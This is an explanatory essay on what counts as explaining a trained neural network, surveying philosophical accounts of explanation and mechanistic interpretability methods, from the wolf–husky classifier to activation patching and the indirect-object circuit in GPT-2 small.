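# What kinds of explanation neural networks admit

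## What there is to explain in a trained network, and what counts as an explanation

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In a network that labels photographs, the input is the brightness values of the pixels and the output is a score for each label, such as "wolf" or "husky". Layers of simple units lie between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25, the activation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is the input to the next layer. Big networks have billions of weights, but each step is about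 as simple as the calculation above.

Nobody types the weights in. They usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The people who run the training supply examples and a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The usual method, gradient descent, then changes all the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest:

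θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is all the weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and η is a small number that sets the step size.

A network with a single weight w, whose output is w times its input, illustrates the arithmetic. Its only training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6, so the squared-error loss is L = (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope there is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.05 the update gives w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps move w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

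Anyone could have worked out the 3 in this toy case in advance, but nobody can do the same for a real network. People choose the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the data and the objective, but they do not write the solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built. As a result, they point out, researchers can read every weight exactly, rerun any computation and change any number in it, and still not know how the network does its task. This inability to grasp a system's workings even with full access to it is called opacity. Size is only part of the difficulty, since a large collection of molecules is also a complex system. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to the internal patterns that networks learn,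 which are long vectors with no obvious interpretation. It is disputed whether having every weight amounts to having an explanation. Salmon (1978) posed a similar puzzle about an imagined being who knows all of nature's regularities and the exact state of the universe.

### The wolf classifier, and three things to explain about it

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a deliberately bad classifier that is simple enough to try every idea of explanation on. Its task was to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, in effect a single trained unit, on top of an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. They used twenty photos, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further photos, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background near the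 bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. The researchers wanted this result, but the classifier acquired the rule through fitting, without anyone writing it.

The team then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Next the students saw the same photos with an explanation attached to each prediction: a simple linear model, fitted around that one photo, that picks out the patches of the image with the most weight in the result. Now 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. (The same people answered twice, so some of the gain may come from a second look.)

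Each of those explanations accounts for one output, such as the label "wolf" for this photo of a husky. A second explanandum, or thing to be explained, is the classifier's general ability, which includes how it gets photos right and what it will do with new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this to be what people mostly want when they ask for an explanation of a network. A third is the outcome of training, here why fitting on these twenty photos produced a snow detector rather than a wolf detector. The explanation lies in the data, because snow separated the two classes perfectly and relying on it therefore raised the loss on no training example.

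These questions are easy to confuse. Someone may know that snow raised the wolf score for a photo without knowing which activations carry information about snow. Knowing that all the training wolves stood in snow also doesn't establish whether the classifier responds to snow, brightness, or the absence of grass. "Why Should I Trust You?", which reports the wolf experiment, notes that explaining one prediction isn't enough to justify trust in the whole model. It proposes explaining a small set of inputs, chosen to cover the most important components with little repetition. These explanations cover more predictions, but they still don't describe the steps by which the network computes a score from pixels.

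All of these questions concern the network. Scientists also use networks to predict or explain the world, but success at one task does not carry over to the other. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf argue in *From Observation to Insight* (2026) that interpreting a model is not yet interpreting the world. They cite networks, trained by other researchers on planetary orbits, that predicted the planets' paths accurately, though tests of their internals found nothing like Newton's mechanics. Someone who explained such a network correctly would learn about its shortcuts but nothing new about planets. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a related point, that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Using networks as models of human thought is a third task, which depends on comparing them with people. A network can be worth explaining even if no brain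 resembles it.

### What philosophers have taken an explanation to be

A guidebook can describe a bird accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants explained. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have tried to say what such a description lacks. They have not agreed, but each of the main proposals identifies something real about the wolf classifier.

The covering-law account treats an explanation as a deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, and then the mercury warms and expands by more than the glass did. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer. Hempel and Oppenheim require only that the explanandum follow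 from the premises, that the premises include at least one general law that the deduction needs, and that the premises be testable and true. A good explanation could therefore have served as a prediction if someone had put it together before the event. In the classifier's case, the deduction is that it labels every photo with snow "wolf", this photo has snow, and so it labels this photo "wolf".

The first premise may not be a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the accident that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. The snow rule falls between the two, since it should hold for new photos of the same sort but applies to only one classifier. A more serious problem is that the deduction can also run backwards, from the output to the input. This classifier outputs "husky" whenever a photo has neither snow nor a light background,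 so one can deduce from the label "wolf" that the photo has one or the other, but the label does not explain the snow. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is a flagpole whose height can be calculated from the length of its shadow but not explained by it.

Wesley Salmon first looked to statistics for what was missing. We can validly deduce that a man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant from the premise that no man who takes them does, but the pills have nothing to do with it. On Salmon's statistical-relevance account, a factor C helps to explain an outcome B within a population A only if it changes the probability of B: P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). An explanation then sorts the population into groups that no further relevant factor can split. The classifier fits this account, because among the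 sixty photos, snow or a light background raises the probability of "wolf" from nearly zero to nearly one, and once that is fixed, fur colour and pose change nothing. But different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. In the twenty training photos, all the wolves and only the wolves stand in snow, so no calculation on those photos could show whether the classifier uses the wolf or the snow.

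Salmon's later account replaced the statistics with physical processes. He defined a causal process as one that can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, whereas a dent in a moving shadow disappears unless something maintains it. On this account, explaining an event means tracing the processes and collisions that led to it and that make it up. In a network, one could trace the effect of a changed pixel through each layer to the output. Christopher Hitchcock objected, using billiard balls, that processes carry irrelevant marks too. A ball carries chalk from the cue as well as momentum, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. Fur colour is similarly irrelevant in the wolf case, because changing it alters the activations but not the label. Tracing everything doesn't help either. A record of every molecule in an expanding gas would leave out that countless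 other arrangements of molecules would have produced the same final pressure. A record of all the arithmetic for one snowy photo would likewise leave out that other snowy photos get the same label.

James Woodward's interventionist account uses experiments to determine what is relevant. An intervention sets a variable inside a system to a chosen value, so that any change downstream is due to that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) requires that the manipulation affect the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. A causal explanation must then let us answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" If the snow rule is right, removing the snow should switch the label to "husky", and recolouring the fur should not. Woodward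 uses "invariance" for how far such answers hold, which is a matter of degree. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly until someone stretches the spring too far, and the snow rule may likewise fail on photos quite unlike the sixty in the test.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on a real deep network, a version of the image classifier ResNet50 that distinguishes Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Analysis had suggested that a person near the dog counted against "husky". When researchers inserted a person into sixty photos, the average "husky" score fell from 0.377 to 0.265. Inserting zeros in place of the person lowered it only to 0.342. This control separates the effect of the person from the effect of covering part of the picture. The wolf classifier would need a similar control, perhaps a white sheet on the ground,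 to separate the effect of snow from that of brightness. Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare such interventions with the methods neuroscientists use to switch groups of neurons on and off. Networks are much easier to study this way, since an experimenter can set any activation to any value and repeat the run exactly, and so the interventionist account has the most to offer in practice.

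Philip Kitcher held that to explain is to unify. He thought science advances when people derive many facts by reusing a few patterns of argument, the stricter the better. A candidate pattern for the classifier is that training favours any cue that separates the classes in the training data, whether or not the cue has to do with the task. This pattern accounts for the snow rule and, plausibly, the malamute network's use of grass and human heads. The wolf study contains another instance, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same source but 57.3% on real websites, because it relied on header information and authors' names. After the researchers removed many such cues by hand, a second version scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) and higher on the websites (69.0%). One pattern covers a photo classifier,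 a much larger image network and a text classifier, which none of the single-case explanations does. But unification does not give explanations a direction. With Newton's laws, one can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or the present from the future, using the same pattern, yet most people would call only the first derivation an explanation.

Bas van Fraassen thought it was a mistake to search for one correct relation between theory and fact. "An explanation is an answer to a why-question," van Fraassen (1980) writes in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, and the context of the question supplies both a contrast and a sense of what would be relevant. "Why 'wolf'?" may mean why the label was "wolf" and not "husky", or why this photo got the label and the nearly identical one next to it did not. The malamute study shows that the contrast matters. The image fragments that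 most supported "malamute" looked much like those that most supported "husky", so neither set on its own could explain the choice between the two breeds. The researchers found the grass and the human heads when they looked for differences.

Kitcher and Salmon replied that if context can supply any relevance relation, then the position of the stars can explain the time of someone's death. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out such relations, but this answer helps little where scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something, as they often do in research on networks. A more modest claim survives the objection. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), which proposes criteria for robust explanations of AI systems, notes that one can argue for different types of explanation for different goals. A user deciding whether to trust the wolf classifier needs to know only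 about the snow, whereas someone who has to repair it also needs to know about the training photos. But removing the snow changes the label regardless of anyone's interests.

Much of the research on the insides of networks uses mechanistic explanation, which is related to the causal accounts and shows how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation of the wolf classifier would identify the units that respond to bright ground and trace how their activations raise the score for "wolf".

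### Marr's levels

An explanation can cite causes and still use the wrong level of description. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that to understand a machine that processes information, one has to answer three questions: what it computes and why, what algorithm and representation of the data it uses, and how it is physically implemented.

A pocket calculator that totals a shopping bill computes addition. Marr, whose own example was a supermarket cash register, showed that we can also explain why addition is the right operation. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till or on whether the customer pays for them in two piles. Together, these constraints define addition. Different algorithms can carry out the same operation. A pocket calculator typically adds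 decimal digits from the right and carries, while a general-purpose computer converts the numbers to binary first. The same algorithm can also take different physical forms, since a child with a pencil may follow the one the calculator uses.

The levels are only loosely connected, and a puzzle may have its answer at just one of them. For example, many computer programs return 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, where a pocket calculator returns 0.3. The explanation is at the level of representation, because binary notation cannot express one tenth exactly. Neither the theory of addition nor the physics of transistors explains the result.

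For a trained network, people know only the bottom level, the multiplications and additions on computer chips. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that there is almost nothing left to find out about it formally. The algorithm has to be discovered. The top level is also unknown, though this is less obvious. The engineers of a calculator had the theory of addition before they built anything, and they can check the device against it. A network's designers have only an intention, and training may produce something else. The wolf classifier was right in eight of the ten predictions that the students saw, but anyone who concluded that it computes the difference between wolves and huskies would have been wrong about what it computes, which is Marr's first question.

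## Whether knowing every weight already explains a network

Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can calculate the output. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this calculation already explains the output, and that people who call large networks unexplainable confuse explanation with understanding. They reject the common belief in medical AI that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate.

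Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. It is a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers and about eleven million weights, and its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. In tests it agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of images when there were four grades to choose from, and on 87% when it only had to separate dense tissue from the rest. The argument that such a network is explainable has three premises and a conclusion:

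1. Whether something explains an output depends only on how the two are related. On the standard accounts, an explanation entails the output with the help of a law, makes it probable, or describes the causal processes or the organised parts that produce it.
2. A description of the network's weights and connections, together with the input, is related to the output in these ways.
3. Making the description longer or more detailed does not break the relation.
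4. Therefore the outputs of a trained network have explanations, however large the network is.

The deductive explanation of why the network grades a mammogram "dense" derives the grade from the pixel values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network chooses the grade with the highest score. The same facts also describe signals passing from layer to layer, which satisfies Salmon's causal account, and identify parts (units and layers) and their activities, which satisfies the mechanistic account.

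The statistical version is less convincing. Here Erasmus and colleagues explain something different, the network's accuracy, by citing the training procedure and the data. But nobody could have derived the figure of 77% from those, so the developers had to measure it.

The premise that complexity does not make an explanation less valid is hard to fault. To explain why a steel bearing rolls towards a magnet, one can cite the law that magnetic fields attract iron, or also include the distance, the friction of the table and the laws of motion. The longer explanation is harder to follow but no less valid.

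The real disagreement is about relevance, the problem in Salmon's birth control pills example. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a sound explanation with an irrelevant remark added is still an explanation, though a much worse one, but they say the complexity of a network isn't irrelevant in that way. That seems right for the exact scores, which almost any change to the weights would shift. But it seems wrong for explaining why the network chose "dense" and not "fatty", since much of the arithmetic could have come out differently without changing the grade. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart requires that an explanation contain no irrelevant information. By that standard, the list of weights doesn't itself explain the grade, though it may contain the information needed to explain it.

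### What the arithmetic leaves unanswered

In one sense, the list of weights is enough to answer every what-if question about the network. To find out what would happen if a pixel were darker, one can change the pixel and redo the sums. But each answer covers a single case. A radiologist may want to know whether the network would still output "dense" if the images came from a different scanner. Someone would have to run many images and look for a pattern, and that pattern would be the explanation. The list is also so long that reading out its eleven million weights at one per second would take more than four months, before any multiplication.

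Sullivan (2022) describes, and then disputes, a similar worry that deep networks seem to answer few what-if questions when we use them to understand the world. Erasmus and colleagues decline to make Woodward's interventionist account a condition of explainability because it requires explanations that are deeper or more satisfying, which they regard as a separate virtue. But whether an explanation covers a new scanner has little to do with how satisfying anyone finds it.

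They do offer a remedy for unusable explanations. They call it interpretation, which means turning an explanation into another that somebody understands better. On their view, the researchers who highlighted the snow in the wolf photos were interpreting an explanation that already existed. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of the two should be called the explanation. But it also matters in practice, because if the list already explains the mammogram grades, a hospital has no reason to choose a less accurate network for the sake of explainability and should ask for better interpretations instead.

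Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the same facts but reach a different view. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that someone who did understand the trained network would have a language for describing its workings, and could use that language to write such a network directly, without training it.

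### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

It is hard to tell whether a method produces understanding when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated the first ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

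They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) The transistors do small jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and none of these jobs is specific to one game. But someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

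The other analyses had mixed results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct connection with brightness. A statistical test of influence correctly detected that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction. A technique that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six signals did better, detecting the clock that paces the chip and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of the analyses recovered what electrical engineering students learn about how the chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, using adders made of logic gates, which are themselves made of transistors.

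This is a clear counterexample to the idea that complete data and unlimited interventions are enough for understanding. The lesions also give reason to doubt that a unit in a network exists for a particular task just because deleting the unit makes that task fail.

But the chip does have a good explanation, and Jonas and Kording blame the methods for missing it, so the study does not show that trained networks are beyond explanation. They think the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Researchers who study networks can choose every input, but they don't know which components to expect. A small team designed the 6502 in modules, whereas nobody designed a trained network's solution, and it may not have modules. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* argues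 that deep learning is hard to divide into the kind of levels other sciences use, because it is often unclear whether a behaviour is due to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data.

### Which kinds of opacity full access removes

Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. A complete record of a network contains all those elements but does not distinguish them from the rest. Humphreys also complained that computers work too fast for people to follow. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that speed is not the problem, because people can inspect even a very fast calculation afterward.

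Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Full access to a network provides nearly all of this, since a researcher can log every activation. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program runs, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Being able to read the code guarantees neither. Creel also points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the network learns. People wrote the first, but the second is not spelled out in the weights.

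The philosopher Florian Boge separates how-opacity, which concerns how training changes a network in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. The finished weights contain no record of how they came about. Even a saved copy of every training step would only record the changes, not why they together produced, for example, a snow detector. Full access to the network doesn't remove what-opacity either. As Beisbart reports Boge's point, a network's variables and parameters lack content about the subject matter. An activation of 1.3 in the mammogram network, for example, has no label such as "white tissue".

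### Having an explanation and understanding by means of it

Erasmus and colleagues can accept all of this, because they hold that opacity is an obstacle to understanding but not to explanation. They draw on the philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa. Strevens says that understanding is grasping a correct explanation, and that grasping is a psychological state. Khalifa describes it as a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge. On both views, understanding something requires an explanation of it, but a person can have the explanation and still not understand, like a student who has copied down a proof without following it.

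Philosophers who, like van Fraassen, tie explanation to its audience may object that something that helps nobody understand is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that even if understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that every explanation produces understanding. They add that understanding varies from person to person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist cannot. This second point won't persuade philosophers like van Fraassen, who expect explanations to vary in the same way.

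According to Beisbart, to understand why something is so, a person needs an explanation that is free of irrelevant information and correct, at least in its central respects. The person must also accept it, have good reason to, and be able to draw inferences from it. Beisbart wrote these conditions for scientists who use networks to understand things like the weather, but they apply equally well to understanding a network. Someone with a list of all the weights meets the conditions of correctness and justification, because the list is exact. Apart from the dispute about relevance, they lack only the ability to draw inferences from it.

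According to Alison Hills, a person who understands why something happened can follow the explanation, put it in their own words, and work out what would have happened in a similar case with slightly different facts. Someone who knows the snow rule can do all of this for the wolf classifier, but nobody can do the same with the weights of the mammogram network in their head.

One might reply that a person who can use a computer to rerun the network on any input has the ability that understanding requires. Beisbart doubts this, because the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, while most people who ask about understanding want to know what humans can manage on their own. Long practice is not enough either, because someone who has watched a network handle thousands of storms may predict its forecasts by feel without having an explanation for them.

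### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding is closely related to compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the idea, a person understands a set of observations if they have something shorter that lets them reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For an ideal pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of positions. Purely random data have no shorter version, so there is nothing in them to understand.

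The proposal accounts for what is wrong with a list of eleven million weights as an explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a problem with it. A zip file is shorter than the original document and reproduces it exactly, but zipping a document doesn't usually help people understand it better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. This is surely true, but it would be circular as a definition of understanding.

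Something like the zip file turns up in practice. Researchers have trained small networks to imitate larger ones that classify ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Lillicrap and Kording report that the imitations can't readily be made with fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people can't make sense of these smaller networks either. Other researchers have converted networks into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. People find small trees easy to follow, but Erasmus and colleagues note that the trees that match useful networks tend to be very large, and that cutting them down makes them less accurate. The abilities Hills describes offer a way out of the circle, because a short description helps if a person can use it to say what would happen in similar cases.

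Lillicrap and Kording doubt that many networks have a short description. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a similarly short way to judge a position in Go, which they estimate has about 10^1600 plausible games. Object recognition may be even harder to describe briefly. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, and these facts don't follow from any principle. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people should, for now, study the recipe (the architecture, the loss and the learning rule) because it is short. However, knowing the recipe is not enough to tell whether a particular classifier relies on snow. Their argument is also limited to descriptions that could replace a network without losing performance, and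 they allow that a rougher model of something like eye movements could be useful.

Some networks are simpler inside than their size suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify the state of all the units at any moment. That network is linear, which makes it much easier to analyse than the ones people use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses networks that appear only to memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start to get new examples right. Measures of their internal complexity typically fall at that point, as if a more compact solution had replaced the memorised one. But people may not be able to follow a compact solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi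 conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".

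## Explaining a network by its parts and how they work together

Biologists usually explain a heartbeat by naming the chambers and valves, saying what each one does, and showing how the order of events moves the blood, rather than by quoting a law. A mechanistic explanation of a network has the same form. It includes far less detail than the full list of weights but more than the snow rule, because it has to cover what happens between input and output.

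The definition of a mechanism that philosophers quote most comes from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000). They say a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities in a heart include valves, and their activities include opening and closing. The organisation matters because a heart with all the right parts wouldn't pump if its valves faced the wrong way. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen write of parts and operations instead, but they give organisation just as much importance.

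Craver later proposed a test of whether something belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole should change the part. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, passes because damage to it impairs memory for new events and memorising something changes its activity. The heart doesn't pass, because although stopping it stops a person memorising, memorising a list of words hardly alters how it pumps. Jonas and Kording applied only the first half of this test when they lesioned the games chip, which may be one reason they found so many transistors with no special connection to any game.

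Each part can itself be a mechanism. A chamber of the heart contracts because its muscle cells shorten, and the cells shorten because protein filaments slide past one another. The explanation stops at whatever level people in the field find unproblematic, so a cardiologist can leave out the atoms.

### Taking a network apart and rebuilding a piece of it

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that people should study complex networks the way they study organisms. Methods that explain one prediction at a time reveal little about how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond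 both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains this error and makes it possible to predict others like it.

Kästner and Crook divide the work into three steps, as does Rabiza (2026) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Decomposition breaks the behaviour into smaller tasks. Localisation assigns each task to a component that may carry it out. Recomposition puts the pieces back together, for example in a working model, to check that they produce the behaviour.

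Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied how the image network InceptionV1 detects curves. For each unit in the early layers, they generated the picture that activated it most, then sorted the units into families by these pictures. They traced the weights back from the curve detectors and found that units that respond to simple edge patterns feed units that respond to lines and slight curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. To check whether the detectors had specialised in a few curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled, and the detectors responded to them all.

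Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the same plan, and its units responded to test images much as the trained units did. Lillicrap and Kording had suggested that someone who understood a network could write one directly, and this researcher did so for curve detection. The trained network has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm takes a few sentences to describe.

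Choosing the parts is harder than this case suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the parts engineers build in, such as units and layers, often don't match how a trained network divides its work. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tries to divide up the weights instead, and allows that there may be no separate mechanisms to find. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that researchers also have to choose their smallest unit in advance and usually assume that it performs just one operation. It adds that different analyses can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

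Strict mechanists may object that a network isn't a mechanism at all. They want every relevant part described down to the hardware, but a network is mathematics that chips carry out as operations on large tables of numbers, with no physical component for each unit. Rabiza replies that an account of the functional parts is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits some physical structure. Such a sketch seems sufficient for most questions about networks. For example, the wolf classifier would respond to snow on any computer that ran it correctly, so explaining that response doesn't require describing the hardware.

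### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, researchers replace its activation with one that no longer carries information about the current input, and see what happens to the output. This is called ablation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the three usual replacements. If f(x) is the component's activation on input x, then:

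- zero ablation sets f(x) to 0;
- mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a set of inputs;
- interchange ablation sets it to f(x̃), the activation on another input x̃.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can affect the result. Suppose a component's activation is 11 for wolves and 9 for huskies, and the next layer subtracts 10. Zero ablation leaves that layer with −10 instead of the usual 1 or −1, and the output may change just because −10 is so far outside the normal range. Mean ablation leaves it with 0, which removes the difference between the animals and little else.

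Interchange ablation is the basis of activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies:

1. They run the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and save its activations.
2. They run it on a recording of rain, which it classifies correctly.
3. They run it on the rain again, but replace the activation of one module with the saved activation from the vacuum cleaner.
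4. They compare the scores with those from the ordinary rain run, and repeat the procedure for each module.

Patching the first module raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the answer. Patching either of the next two modules on its own also changed the answer, but patching later ones did not, so the early modules carry information that affects the answer. They may only pass on simpler properties of the sound that later layers need, so this result doesn't show that they recognise vacuum cleaners.

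Patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of slopes:

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

Here M is a measure of the output, such as the score for one class, and ∂M/∂f is the rate at which M changes with the activation f. If this slope is 3 and the activation differs by 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. The method assumes that M changes linearly with f, so the estimate can be wrong where the relationship is curved.

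### A circuit that chooses between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, chooses the name that should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The task is still a common test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The circuit that Wang and colleagues found is now so well known that GPT-5 can recite its main parts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces one such answer. This makes it harder to test whether an AI system can discover the circuit for itself.

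GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads. At each word, an attention head assigns a weight to that word and every earlier word, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word separately.

The researchers measured the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's effect along one route and leaves its other routes alone. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

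Three heads near the end raised the logit difference directly. They gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and tests of their weights showed that they copy nearly any name they attend to. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influenced this choice, and for the heads that influenced those. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
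| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | Record the same position, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
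| Name mover heads | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The main steps are to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. To find out how the heads discard "John", the researchers patched in signals that gave the wrong position for the first "John". The logit difference fell nearly as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these early heads mainly pass on where the repeated name stands rather than which name it is, which nobody could have learned from the model's answers alone.

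Surprisingly, ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The backup heads complicate Craver's test, because removing the name movers hardly changes the result even though they produce it in normal conditions.

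The team therefore set three standards for the circuit. One of them, faithfulness, requires F(C) to be close to F(M), where F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) is that of the circuit C with all other heads switched off by mean ablation. The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of F(M), so faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit.

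Completeness is stricter. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K should have the same effect on the circuit as on the model:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

The circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or removed whole groups, but failed when they built K step by step to maximize the gap. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the model contains ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The sets that produced large gaps usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. On the third standard, minimality, every head contributed something, though some contributed only about 1%.

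The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting a sentence about Mary's good day in the middle made the model favour "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John, the model favoured "John" 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

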